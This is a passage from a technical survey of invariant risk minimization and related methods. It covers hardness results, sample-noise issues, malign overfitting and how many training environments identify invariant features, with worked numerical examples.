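Judging whether a particular Z meets these conditions requires background knowledge. In a test on land-cover types in satellite data, with Africa as the target, ZIN reached 66.1% accuracy with location as Z and 62.5% with climate variables, compared with 58.3% for ERM. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy with climate to a violation of the first condition, since climate helps to predict land cover directly. In another test, on photographs where smiling correlates with gender, they hid the gender labels and gave ZIN other annotations, such as age and eyeglasses. Its accuracy in the worst test environment rose from 47.6% with one annotation to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% with environments based on gender itself.

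Lin and colleagues' guarantee covers feature selection and, in an extension, linear maps of the inputs. They have no guarantee for general nonlinear feature maps, which matter most for images.

### Searching for an invariant subset

Even with environment labels and unlimited data, finding the invariant features may take too long. Gu and colleagues study a problem that looks much easier than learning features from pixels. There are two environments, and Φ may only select a subset S of d measured inputs. The learner knows the exact covariance matrix Σ⁽ᵉ⁾ of the inputs in each environment, as well as the vector u⁽ᵉ⁾ of their covariances with the label. The best linear weights on S in environment e are then

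β⁽ᵉ⁾ = (Σ_S⁽ᵉ⁾)⁻¹ u_S⁽ᵉ⁾,

where the subscript S means that we keep only the entries for the inputs in S. The question is whether any subset has the same non-zero weights in both environments. Checking one subset only requires solving two systems of linear equations. But 40 inputs have about a trillion subsets, and the number doubles with each additional input.

Gu and colleagues prove that this yes-or-no question is NP-hard. This means that if an algorithm could always answer it in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size), then every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time could also be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that this is impossible, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

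The proof translates a standard NP-hard problem, 3SAT, into a search for an invariant subset. A 3SAT problem is a list of k clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all of them. Seven of the eight possible settings of a clause's three terms satisfy it. Gu and colleagues create one input for each of these seven settings in every clause, plus one extra input, so d = 7k + 1.

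In the first environment, the inputs are uncorrelated, with variance 1 and covariance 1 with the label. Every input therefore has weight 1, whichever subset it belongs to. An invariant subset must also have weights of 1 in the second environment, where the covariances are as follows:

- Two inputs have covariance 1 if their settings contradict each other, either because they are different settings of the same clause or because they give a shared variable opposite values. Otherwise, their covariance is 0.
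- The extra input has covariance 1/2 with every other input.
- Each input has variance 5d, apart from a small correction for clauses that contain both a variable and its negation.
- The covariance with the label is 5d + 1/2 for an ordinary input and 5d + k/2 for the extra one.

For the weights to be 1, each selected input's covariances with the whole subset, including its own variance, must add up to its covariance with the label. For an ordinary input, this total must be 5d + 1/2. The ordinary inputs contribute only whole numbers, so the subset must include the extra input to supply the half. No two ordinary inputs in the subset can contradict each other, because each contradiction would add 1 to the total. For the extra input, the total must be 5d + k/2, so the subset must contain exactly k ordinary inputs. Since two settings of the same clause contradict each other, the subset must contain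 one setting per clause, and together these settings form an assignment that satisfies the whole list.

For example, a single clause gives eight inputs, so 5d = 40. For one setting together with the extra input, the equation for each input is 40 + 0.5 = 40.5, and the weights are 1, as in the first environment. The setting alone has weight 40.5/40, or 1.0125, so it is not invariant. Adding another setting introduces a contradiction, so the equation fails. The invariant subsets are therefore the seven pairs of one setting and the extra input, one pair for each way of satisfying the clause.

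The problem also stays hard when it has only one solution, because assignments and subsets match exactly. 3SAT remains NP-hard, under a randomised form of reduction, even if we know that at most one assignment satisfies the formula. The translation then produces at most one invariant subset with non-zero weights, so a subset can be identifiable and still be computationally hard to find. The problem also remains hard if the covariance matrices have only a few non-zero entries per row, or if every wrong subset gives clearly different predictions in the two environments.

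Finding an approximate answer is also hard. In the construction, the correct weights are all 0 or 1, so rounding a close enough approximation would recover the subset. Gu and colleagues measure the error by the squared difference in predictions, relative to the mean square of the label. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below 1/(20d), and a finer construction raises this bound to d^(−ε) for any fixed ε > 0. More data would not lower the bound, since the learner already knows the covariances exactly.

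In ordinary variable selection, finding the best small set of predictors is also NP-hard, but the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, predicts reasonably well in polynomial time even when it selects the wrong variables. Gu and colleagues' result implies that there is no comparable fallback for invariance without further assumptions. Their theorem is about subsets of measured inputs, however. IRM also allows feature maps that mix the inputs, and the proof does not directly cover the search over those maps.

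### Exact invariance under sampling noise

With finite data, the set of invariant feature maps may be empty or contain only useless ones. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with the two-bit model, in which the digit X₁ disagrees with the label with probability α and the colour X₂ with probability β. They take three environments with α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. IRM and its scalar relaxation both learn an invariant predictor, 0.5·X₁. They then imitate sampling noise by changing each probability by at most 0.005:

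| Environment | α | β | Average label when X₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.105 | 0.510 |
| 2 | 0.255 | 0.195 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.251 | 0.302 | 0.498 |

The averages are no longer equal, so a strict test rejects the digit, and the scalar relaxation returns the zero predictor. An error of 0.005 in α is typical for a sample of about 7,500 examples. A larger sample would bring the averages closer together, but they would still almost never be exactly equal.

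IRMv1 tolerates some noise because its penalty is not a strict constraint. For small penalty weights λ, its predictions in the noisy environments were close to those in the exact ones. As λ increased, the predictions dropped abruptly to zero. The weight therefore has to be large enough to discourage spurious features but small enough for the sample size. Kamath and colleagues suggest that λ could grow with the sample size at a suitable rate, but they know of no principled way to choose it.

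In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) allow some slack by minimising the training risk over predictors whose average squared derivative under rescaling is at most ε. They then derive bounds on how many examples are sufficient. In these bounds, H is the number of candidate predictors, δ is the permitted probability of failure, ν is the permitted excess risk, and L and L′ are the largest possible values of the loss and of its derivative.

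| Kind of shift | Examples sufficient for ERM | Examples sufficient for IRM with slack |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | (8L²/ν²)·log(2H/δ) | the larger of (8L²/ν²)·log(4H/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²)·log(2/δ) |
| Spurious features that are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it | no number is enough | (16L′⁴/ε²)·log(2H/δ) |

With a million candidates, a 5% probability of failure, ν = ε = 0.1 and L = L′ = 1, the bounds under covariate shift are about 14,000 examples for ERM and 14,600 for IRM, so neither method has much advantage. In the second row, the bound for IRM is about 28,000 examples, and ERM converges to a predictor that uses the spurious features.

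The second guarantee bounds the squared distance between the learned weights and those of the invariant predictor by ε. Under this guarantee, halving the distance takes 16 times as many examples, compared with four times as many for regression on known features. The comparison is only suggestive, because both figures come from upper bounds. The guarantee also assumes that the environments differ enough, that the candidates include the right predictor, and that they exclude predictors close to zero, which would satisfy the constraint trivially.

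Ahuja and colleagues also trained networks on several versions of Colored MNIST, using between 1,000 and 60,000 examples. IRM and ERM had similar test errors under covariate shift. In the version where a hidden cause linked the colour to the label, ERM's test error was 70%, while IRM's was 45%, only slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Fitting the training data perfectly

Large neural networks often fit every training example, and in ordinary prediction this tends to do little harm. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that it can make invariance unattainable. In their model, the label y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the input is a point in d dimensions:

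x = y·μ_c + θ·y·μ_s + Gaussian noise.

The direction μ_c carries the core signal, which is the same in every environment. The direction μ_s is perpendicular to it and carries the spurious signal, whose strength θ varies between −1 and 1. The training data come from two environments, one with θ = 1 and one with a different θ. The aim is to learn a linear classifier with a low robust error, which is the highest error rate over all values of θ.

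Wald and colleagues show that, in some versions of this problem, the following results each hold with probability at least 99%. A suitable algorithm reaches a robust error as low as one likes. A simple average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, classifies them all correctly and keeps each at least a certain distance, called the margin, from the decision boundary. Any algorithm whose classifier fits the training data with such a margin has a robust error of at least one half, which is no better than guessing. The problem can be chosen to make the margin as small as one likes.

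To see where the robust error comes from, let a be the classifier's weight along the core signal times the strength of that signal, and let b be the same product for the spurious signal. The error rate at θ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds (a + θb)/(σ‖w‖), where w is the classifier's weight vector and σ² is the noise variance in each coordinate. If b is at least as large as a, some θ between −1 and 1 makes this ratio zero, so the error rate at that θ is one half.

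Fitting all the data forces b to be large. In high dimensions, each example consists mostly of its own noise, which is nearly perpendicular to the noise in the others. To keep an example at a distance from the boundary, the classifier has to include part of that example in its weights. Each example from the first environment also contains the spurious signal, so that signal builds up in the weights as the classifier fits all of them. If the spurious signal is strong enough relative to the core signal, b ends up larger than a.

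In these problems, a linear classifier can fit the training data using only μ_c. But no algorithm can reliably distinguish this classifier from the many others that fit equally well, because the data contain too little information about the direction of μ_c.

The algorithm that succeeds uses half of the examples to build one classifier for each environment, and the other half to choose how to combine the two classifiers. The combination must give examples with positive labels the same average score in both environments. If θ is 1 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, weights of −0.5 and 1 cancel the spurious signal and leave half of the core signal. The invariance requirement now determines two numbers instead of d, so the combined classifier is much less likely to satisfy it by fitting noise.

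Wald and colleagues tested this in simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other. In low dimensions, IRMv1 and several other invariance methods had clearly lower robust errors than ERM. Above about 100 dimensions, these methods began to fit the training data perfectly and their advantage shrank, until IRMv1's error almost matched ERM's. The two-stage method kept its advantage. IRMv1's loss of advantage is consistent with the earlier result that a low training risk limits how large its penalty can be.

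A similar pattern appeared on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with artificial backgrounds. Penalising differences between backgrounds in the rate of missed positives worked for small models but not for those with 1,000 or more features, which fitted the training data perfectly. In the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the difference by about 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

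The theorem applies to linear classifiers and requires particular strengths for the two signals, so it does not imply that every network with perfect training accuracy relies on spurious features. Wald and colleagues expect it to extend to nonlinear models because a reasonable method should at least succeed in the linear case, but they leave the proof to later work. The practical advice, to impose invariance on held-out data, is easy to follow whether or not the theorem extends.

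### Problems with more structure

NP-hardness rules out a fast algorithm for every problem of a given kind, but some of those problems may still be easy. Gu and colleagues describe a group that is. Their estimator starts from pooled least squares and adds a penalty for each input according to how unstable it is. It minimises

½ · (average squared error over the environments) + γ · Σ c_j·|b_j|, summing over the inputs j,

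where b_j is the weight on input j and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To compute c_j, the method considers every set of at most k inputs that includes j, measures how much the best prediction from that set varies between environments, and takes the smallest value. An input that belongs to some small invariant set therefore has c_j = 0 and incurs no penalty. Once the c_j are known, the rest is a convex problem, much like the lasso.

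In the three-variable model with noise variances 10 and 20, k = 1 is enough. X₁ on its own has the same weight in both environments, so its c_j is 0. The weight of X₂ differs slightly, which gives a c_j of about 0.061. If we scale the inputs to variance 1 in the pooled data, X₂ drops out when γ reaches about 44, leaving the regression on X₁. The threshold is high because the two environments give only slight evidence that X₂ is unstable. At γ = 0 the method is ERM, and until X₂ drops out, the method uses it less as γ increases. Gu and colleagues regard these intermediate solutions as an advantage if the target is likely to differ only mildly from the source.

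The estimator recovers the invariant predictor if the training environments identify it, γ is large enough, and every invariant input belongs to an invariant set of at most k inputs. The last condition can fail when k is small. Suppose the label is X₁ + X₂ plus independent noise, both inputs have variance 1, and their correlation is 0 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. Regressing the label on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 in the first environment and 1.5 in the second, so with k = 1 the method penalises X₁ even though it is a true cause. With k = 2, the method identifies the pair as invariant.

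A larger k covers more problems but takes more time. With 100 inputs there are 5,050 sets of one or two inputs, compared with about 10³⁰ subsets in all. When the conditions hold, and for moderate values of γ, the error in the weights is at most of the order of

√((log n + k·log d)·d / n).

This is close to the rate for known features, except for the logarithms and the missing E. Extra environments of the same size do not improve this bound, but they help reveal which inputs are unstable.

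Gu and colleagues used the method with k = 2 to predict the daily returns of two property companies from the returns of other large American companies and those of the previous day. They trained on two periods of 100 days and tested on four later ones. The share of variance explained in the worst test period averaged 13% for American Tower and 5% for Simon Property Group. Four competing methods scored between −55% and 5% for the first company and below zero for the second. A negative score means that always predicting zero would have been better. The method's predictions were more stable, but nobody knows the true causes of these returns, so the test cannot show whether the method found them.

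The number of environments needed can also be smaller if we only ask for a guarantee that holds in most cases. *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* (Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai, 2022) gives an example with a chain of n inputs. The first is always 1, each later input normally copies the one before it, and the label copies the last. In each environment, independent coin flips decide which of the later inputs are set to 0 instead. Almost every environment breaks the chain somewhere, so the label is 0 and its relation to the first input appears fixed. Only an environment with no breaks, where the label is 1, shows that the relation isn't fixed. Such an environment has probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or about one in 524,000 for 20 inputs, so we would need on the order of 2ⁿ environments to be sure of seeing one.

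Parulekar and colleagues therefore assume that the training environments and the target are random draws from the same distribution of environments. They consider linear models, selections of inputs, and an approximate form of invariance in which the gradient of the risk with respect to a fixed w is at most ε. With unlimited data from each environment, a number of environments of the order of

(n⁴ + log(1/δ)) / δ′

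is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training environments, the chance that any selection that passes in all of them fails in a new one is then at most δ′. With finite samples, the permitted gradient in the new environment doubles to 2ε, and the number of examples needed from each environment grows roughly as n³/ε², up to logarithms.

The guarantee does not require the training environments to be diverse in any particular way, because a coincidence that persists throughout training will probably persist in the next environment drawn. The guarantee is weaker than a bound on the worst-case risk, since it allows failure in rare environments such as the unbroken chain. Although n⁴ grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ, it is 10,000 for ten inputs, which is many more environments than most datasets contain.

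## How many environments identify a linear feature map

The number of environments a learner needs depends on which feature maps it can choose from and on what it compares across environments. If Φ can only select a subset of the measured inputs, there are finitely many candidates, and two environments can be enough. If Φ can be any matrix, there are often matrices that make an unstable feature look stable in every training environment. Ruling these out can take more environments than there are unstable latent variables.

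### Selecting measured inputs

Invariant causal prediction returns only the inputs common to all the subsets that pass its test, and with high probability every input it returns is a true cause of the label. Peters and colleagues show that this guarantee holds even if nobody knows which inputs each environment disturbed, and even if the data is grouped into the wrong environments. But even with unlimited data, the method may return only part of S\*, the set of true causes, and Gu and colleagues note that its output easily collapses to the empty set when the environments contain too few interventions.

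Fan, Fang and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that errs in the other direction, called environment invariant linear least squares. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that in every environment

Yᵉ = β\*·Xᵉ + εᵉ,

where the weights β\* are zero outside S\* and the noise εᵉ is uncorrelated with the inputs in S\*. The noise may have a different distribution in each environment. The three-variable model with noise variances 10 and 20 therefore fits, although invariant causal prediction rejects even the true cause there.

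The inputs outside S\* are not all equally harmful. Suppose the inputs for telling cows from camels are the animal's shape, the colour of the background and the time of day. The shape is in S\*. The time of day has nothing to do with the errors of a rule based on shape, so including it by mistake only makes the estimated weights slightly noisier. The background does predict those errors, so including it biases the weights, and more data will not remove the bias. Let G be the set of inputs like the background, whose covariance with the noise, averaged over the environments, is not zero. Write β(e, S) for the least-squares weights on a subset S in environment e. The identification condition is then:

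for every subset S that contains an input from G, there are two training environments e and e′ with β(e, S) ≠ β(e′, S).

The method minimises the pooled squared error plus a penalty for violations of invariance. Under this condition it recovers β\*, and with finite data its error shrinks at the best rate possible for ordinary linear regression. The guarantee applies only to the global minimum of the objective, and the known algorithm for finding it takes exponential time, as expected for an NP-hard problem.

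In the three-variable model, X₁ is the cause and G contains only X₂. Each of the two subsets containing X₂ has weights that differ between the two noise variances, so two environments identify β\*. Two environments can still be enough with more inputs if they differ in enough ways to rule out every wrong subset.

The condition fails in the version of the model where only the variance of X₁ changes, because the pair (X₁, X₂) has weights 0.5 and 0.5 in both environments. With unlimited data, the least-squares method always keeps the inputs in S\*, but in a case like this it may also keep effects of the label, and other causes of those effects, if no environment disturbs them.

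### When a third environment decides

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, give an example where two environments leave a tie between subsets and a third breaks it. The label is Y = X₁ + 0.5 plus noise, and X₁ has mean 0, 2 and 5 in the three environments. In the first two environments, X₂ = Y + 0.1 plus noise. In the third, X₂ = X₁ + Y + 0.1 plus noise. Every noise term has variance 0.01, as does X₁ within each environment. The best predictions follow from these equations:

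| Inputs used | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | X₁ + 0.5 | X₁ + 0.5 | X₁ + 0.5 |
| X₂ | 0.67·X₂ + 0.10 | 0.67·X₂ + 0.77 | 0.50·X₂ + 0.20 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5·X₁ + 0.5·X₂ + 0.2 | 0.5·X₁ + 0.5·X₂ + 0.2 | 0.5·X₂ + 0.2 |

In the first two environments, both {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} are invariant. The pair has half the squared error, 0.005 compared with 0.01, so IRM would choose it. In the third environment, the pair's rule overshoots by half of X₁, about 2.5, which is 25 times the standard deviation of the noise. If training includes that environment, {X₁} is the only invariant subset.

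Wu and colleagues assign a probability to every subset, so they do not have to choose between the two while the evidence is tied. For each subset, their method fits one model of the label to the pooled data and a separate model in each environment. It favours subsets for which the pooled model fits the labels about as well as the separate ones. With 200 examples from each of the first two environments, the method split the probability between {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}. Adding the third environment concentrated it on {X₁}. More examples from the first two could not have done this, because in those environments the pooled and separate models agree exactly for both subsets.

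A second example from the same paper has the opposite problem. The label is X₁ + X₂ + 0.1 plus noise, so both inputs are causes, but X₂ has the same distribution in the first two environments. Its contribution looks like part of the noise, so both {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} pass the test. Invariant causal prediction would return X₁ and miss X₂. In the third environment, the mean of X₂ falls from 0.5 to −0.5. This lowers the average label given X₁ by 1, so only {X₁, X₂} remains invariant.

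In simulations with ten inputs, Wu and colleagues varied the number of environments from 2 to 20. In every environment after the first, an intervention changed the equations of at least half of the inputs. With few environments, invariant causal prediction returned the empty set in most runs. With 20, invariant causal prediction, the least-squares method and the Bayesian method each found exactly the right set almost every time. So a handful of environments may be too few in practice even when two could be enough in principle, because finite samples make small differences between environments hard to detect.

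### Mixtures of latent variables

No single pixel in a photograph represents the animal's shape. When the data contain only mixtures of the useful variables, Φ has to undo the mixing, and the candidates for Φ form a continuum. An unstable candidate from a finite list of subsets passes the invariance test only by coincidence, but such coincidences are much easier to find in a continuum. We saw one in the three-variable model, where X₁ and X₂ both predict the label but the combination X₂ − 2X₁ is uncorrelated with it at every noise level.

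Arjovsky and colleagues prove a theorem for the linear case. Their model is

Y = γ·Z₁ + ε and X = S(Z₁, Z₂),

with the following symbols:

- Z₁ contains c latent variables whose relation to the label is fixed, and γ contains their c weights.
- ε is noise with mean zero that is independent of Z₁.
- Z₂ contains the other latent variables. They can be correlated with Z₁ and with ε in any way, and differently in each environment.
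- S is a matrix that mixes the latent variables into d observed inputs. Some linear map must be able to recover Z₁ from X.
- Φ is a d × d matrix of rank r, which means that r of the features it returns are linearly independent.

Suppose that one linear classifier w is best on Φ in all the training environments. The theorem states that w is then best on Φ in every environment that follows the model, provided that there are more than

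d − r + d/r

training environments and that they lie in "linear general position". The second condition means that for every non-zero vector x, the vectors E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε], one from each training environment, span more than d − r dimensions. It is a precise way of requiring the environments to differ enough.

The proof is short. Let v be the weights that the predictor w∘Φ puts on the inputs, and let v\* be the weights of the invariant predictor γ·Z₁. The classifier w is best in environment e exactly when Φ maps the vector

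qᵉ = E[XXᵀ](v − v\*) − E[Xε]

to zero. A matrix of rank r maps only a (d − r)-dimensional space to zero, so all the vectors qᵉ must lie in that space. If v differed from v\*, general position would make them span more than d − r dimensions, which is impossible. So v equals v\*.

The required number of environments comes from counting dimensions. The vector x has d free entries. With E environments, requiring the E vectors to span at most d − r dimensions imposes r(E − d + r) conditions on x. When E exceeds d − r + d/r, there are more conditions than free entries, so for a typical set of environments no x meets them all. Arjovsky and colleagues show that the set of covariance matrices that violate general position has measure zero, so environments drawn at random from a continuous distribution would satisfy it.

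Real environments may not resemble random draws, because an intervention often changes one mechanism and leaves the rest unchanged. The three-variable model is one of these measure-zero exceptions when only the variance of X₁ changes. The vector E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε] is then zero in both environments at x = (−0.5, 0.5), the regression on both inputs minus the causal predictor.

For d = 10, the theorem gives these numbers:

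| Rank r of Φ | d − r + d/r | Fewest environments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 20 |
| 2 | 13 | 14 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |

A higher-rank map needs fewer environments because the same classifier has to be best on more features at once, which is a stricter test. Arjovsky and colleagues regard this as encouraging, since a higher-rank map also discards less information.

Rosenfeld and colleagues object that IRM's objective favours a low training risk but not a high rank r. For a trained linear predictor, the highest available rank is d minus the number of dimensions that the gradients of the training risks span. This is known only after training, so we cannot use the theorem to predict how many environments IRM will need.

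They also point out that the number is very large for high-dimensional inputs. For 784-pixel MNIST images and a map of rank 10, the theorem applies only with at least 853 environments. That number is sufficient, but the theorem doesn't establish what happens with fewer.

Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic, and the examples support this. For a single feature in the three-variable model (d = 2, r = 1), the theorem requires four environments, but two were enough to rule out every predictor except the causal one and zero. In their simulations with ten causes and ten effects, IRMv1 did well with three environments, although the theorem requires 13 for a map that keeps the ten causes. They suspect that in such problems the average label given the features cannot match across even two environments unless Φ extracts the invariant variables, but they do not prove when this holds.

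### One environment for each environmental dimension

For classification, Rosenfeld and colleagues use a more specific model, which allows them to say both when IRM succeeds and when it fails. The label y is 1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. Given the label, the latent variables are Gaussian:

z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c²I) and z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e²I).

The d_c invariant features z_c have the same mean μ_c and variance σ_c² in every environment, while the mean μ_e and variance σ_e² of the d_e environmental features z_e depend on the environment. The learner sees x = f(z_c, z_e), where f loses no information and, in this part of the paper, is linear. It has unlimited data from each of E environments. The label frequency η is the same in all of them, so there is no label shift.

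In this model the log-odds of the label are linear in the features. For a single feature with mean y·m and variance s² given the label, the best coefficient is 2m/s². The predictor that IRM is meant to find uses all of z_c and none of z_e, with weights 2μ_c/σ_c² and an intercept of log(η/(1 − η)). The theorem has two parts:

- If E > d_e and the environments meet certain non-degeneracy conditions, every invariant linear feature map with a non-zero classifier ignores z_e.
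- If E ≤ d_e and the environmental means are linearly independent, some invariant linear feature map uses z_e and has a lower training risk than the intended predictor.

In the second case, the wrong predictor scores better on IRM's objective than the right one, so neither better optimisation nor more data per environment would help. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect this to be the usual case for complex data, where environmental features probably far outnumber environments.

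To see where the threshold comes from, write the features as Az_c + Bz_e and let β be their best classifier. Setting the gradient to zero in environment e gives

σ_e²·BBᵀβ − 2Bμ_e = 2Aμ_c − σ_c²·AAᵀβ.

Nothing on the right depends on the environment. Call it v. If there are more environments than environmental dimensions, the means μ_e are linearly dependent, so there are numbers c_e, not all zero, for which Σc_e·μ_e = 0. Multiplying each equation by c_e and adding them up removes the means:

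(Σc_e·σ_e²)·BBᵀβ = (Σc_e)·v.

Suppose there are two such dependences with different ratios of Σc_e·σ_e² to Σc_e. Both equations can then hold only if BBᵀβ and v are zero. Therefore Bμ_e = 0 in every environment, and since the means span all d_e dimensions, B = 0.

This argument needs two separate linear dependences among the environmental means, but d_e + 1 means in general position have only one, up to a constant factor. The non-degeneracy conditions therefore can't hold when E = d_e + 1, so the guarantee starts at E = d_e + 2. IRM can fail with one environment fewer. In one example, a single environmental feature has mean 1 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 2 and variance 3 in the second, while the invariant feature has mean 0.5 and variance 1 in both. The combination 1.618·z_c + z_e has a best coefficient of 1 in both environments. It classifies 83% and 88% of the examples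 correctly, compared with 69% for the invariant feature, so IRM selects it even though there are more environments than environmental dimensions.

### A case with two environmental dimensions

We can easily construct a failure below the threshold by finding a direction p in the space of environmental features such that p·μ_e is the same multiple of σ_e² in every environment. The feature p·z_e then has the same best coefficient in every environment. Each environment contributes one equation, so a solution exists if the means μ_e are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as environments.

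Suppose there are two training environments with balanced classes, environmental means (1, 0) and (0, 2), and variances 1 and 2. If a classifier could use both environmental features separately, its best weights on them would be (2, 0) in the first environment and (0, 2) in the second, so the pair is not invariant. However, the single feature obtained by projecting onto p = (1, 1)/√2 passes IRM's test, because its best coefficient is the same in both environments. In the first, its mean is 0.707 and its variance is 1, which gives a coefficient of 2 × 0.707/1 = 1.414. In the second, its mean is 1.414 and its variance is 2, which gives 2 × 1.414/2 = 1.414.

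For a feature with mean y·m and standard deviation s, the accuracy is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below m/s. The table compares p·z_e with an invariant feature of mean 0.5 and variance 1, and adds a new environment with mean (−1, 0) and variance 1.

| Features used | First training environment | Second training environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 69% | 69% | 69% |
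| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | 76% | 84% | 24% |
| Both | 81% | 87% | 39% |

IRM selects the map that uses both features over the one that uses only the invariant feature, because both maps satisfy its constraint and using both features gives lower training risk. In the new environment, where the first environmental feature's relationship to the label is reversed, the resulting predictor does worse than guessing.

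The second row illustrates another of Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorems. When E ≤ d_e and the means are linearly independent, there is an invariant predictor that uses only environmental features, and it is more accurate than the intended predictor in every environment where those features are informative enough. With balanced classes, this requires the ratio m/s to be larger for p·z_e than for the best combination of the invariant features. Here the ratio for p·z_e is 0.71 in one training environment and 1 in the other, compared with 0.5 for the best invariant combination. In the paper's simulations, the condition held until the number of environments was roughly d_e − d_c. So if there are many more environmental than invariant features, IRM may select a predictor that ignores the invariant features unless it is trained on a large number of environments.

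If we add the new environment to the training set, direction p is no longer invariant, because its best coefficient there is −1.414. No other direction that uses z_e is invariant either, because the three equations for a·z_c + b·z_e have no real solution in which b is non-zero. Three environments are therefore enough here, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this, since three is only d_e + 1. The example with the factor 1.618 shows that the outcome with d_e + 1 environments depends on the means and variances.

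Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested the threshold with three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, and adding the environmental ones raised this to 99.8% on data like the training data. At test time they reversed the environmental means. IRM did about as badly as ERM on the reversed data with fewer than six training environments, but with more than six it did far better and came close to the intended predictor. With exactly six, it occasionally found the invariant solution, although another predictor had a lower training risk. They suggest that the optimiser easily misses this other predictor because, with six environments, it is a single isolated point. They had to choose the penalty weight and learning rate carefully, since training otherwise often collapsed to the ERM solution.

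### Using more than the average label

The threshold applies to IRM, but other methods can learn more from the same environments. In the case with two environmental dimensions, the feature in direction (1, 1)/√2 has variance 1 given the label in the first environment and 2 in the second, while the invariant feature has variance 1 in both. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear model, comparing these variances reveals every feature that uses z_e, however many environmental dimensions there are, as long as σ_e differs between two environments. Two environments are then enough to identify the invariant features, but IRM misses them because it compares only the average label given the features.

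If σ_e is the same in every environment, comparing variances does not help. Direction p then has the same mean and variance given the label in all the training environments, so its distribution matches exactly. If there are no more environments than environmental dimensions, no method could distinguish p from an invariant feature without further assumptions.

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) studies a model between these two extremes. The classes are balanced, and the invariant features have a fixed Gaussian distribution given the label. The environmental features have a different mean and covariance matrix in each environment. Each covariance matrix is the sum of an arbitrary matrix, which an adversary may choose, and a random matrix GGᵀ, where the entries of G are independent standard Gaussians. The random part makes the environments differ a little in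 every direction.

Their algorithm divides the training environments into groups and uses a new group in each round:

1. Find the projection with the most dimensions that gives the features the same covariance matrix, given the label, in every environment of the group.
2. Apply the projection, and repeat with the next group.
3. Stop when d_c dimensions remain, and fit a classifier on them by ordinary ERM.

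Working in rounds requires fewer environments. Suppose 10 of 1,000 dimensions are invariant. A projection to 10 dimensions has 10,000 entries, and by a rough count each environment supplies 100 equations, so finding the right projection in one step would take more than 100 environments. A projection to 500 dimensions has 500,000 entries, but each environment supplies 250,000 equations, so a few environments are enough to rule out a 500-dimensional match among the environmental features. Each round can therefore remove at least about half of the remaining environmental dimensions. Each round must use a separate group of environments, because the proof relies on that round's covariance matrices being independent of the projections chosen before.

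Chen and colleagues prove that this takes O(log d_e) rounds and that the number of environments per round grows at most logarithmically. The probability of failure shrinks exponentially in d_e. For 1,000 environmental dimensions, repeated halving takes about ten rounds. The theorem does not give the constants, so the exact number of environments needed in practice can't be calculated from it.

The random covariances do not prevent ERM or IRM from failing. For ERM, the lower bound applies to any linear classifier with weights of length 1 whose accuracy in every training environment is at least the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below 2‖μ_c‖/σ. Here σ is the smaller of two standard deviations, that of the invariant features and that of the non-random part of the environmental features. This threshold is low if the invariant features are weak. For example, it is 58% when ‖μ_c‖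 = 0.1 and σ = 1. A classifier that meets the threshold must get at least as much of its average score from the environmental features as from the invariant ones. Reversing the environmental means therefore makes its average score for the correct class zero or negative, and it errs at least half the time. Chen and colleagues state this result for E ≤ d_e. They argue that ERM will normally meet the threshold, since the environmental features are usually much more numerous and carry a stronger signal in training.

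For IRM, they show that if E ≤ d_e and the environmental means are linearly independent, then for almost all covariance matrices Σ_e there is a non-zero vector u with

uᵀΣ_e u = uᵀμ_e in every training environment.

The feature u·z_e then has the same best coefficient in every environment, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. In each environment, the vectors that solve this equation form an ellipsoid through the origin. The proof uses the topological fact that d_e such surfaces in d_e dimensions typically meet in an even number of points. The origin is one of them, so there must be another. In the case with two environmental dimensions, the surfaces are two circles, which meet at the origin and at (½, ½), the direction we found above. Random covariances change the shape of the ellipsoids, but each environment still contributes only one equation, so IRM still needs more environments than environmental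 dimensions. The theorem shows only that IRM's constraint allows the misleading feature. Whether IRM selects it depends on how well the feature predicts in training.

Chen and colleagues tried the methods on simulated data with three invariant and 32 environmental features, using between 3 and 15 training environments. Iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy for the same number of environments. CORAL, an existing method that matches the means and covariances of features while training the classifier, also needed far fewer environments than ERM or IRM. In a second test, on digit images with an added row of noise, they matched features at several layers of a network, which worked better than matching at the last layer only. They did not use their full algorithm in this test because its matching rounds do not account for how well the features predict the label, so it would have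 failed to keep the informative ones.

The logarithmic number depends on strong assumptions. The algorithm must be given the number of invariant dimensions, and the whole distribution of the invariant features given the label must stay the same across environments, whereas IRM only requires the average label given the features to stay the same. In the three-variable model, the distribution of X₁ given the label changes with the noise variance, so matching these distributions would reject the true cause. The environments must also differ in every environmental direction. If cows stand on grass equally often in all the training countries and the pictures of grass look the same, the algorithm keeps the background in every round, because it keeps as many matching dimensions as it can. Chen and colleagues mention that a simpler algorithm needs only a constant number of environments under their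 assumptions, but they call it extremely brittle because it relies heavily on the exact form of the model.

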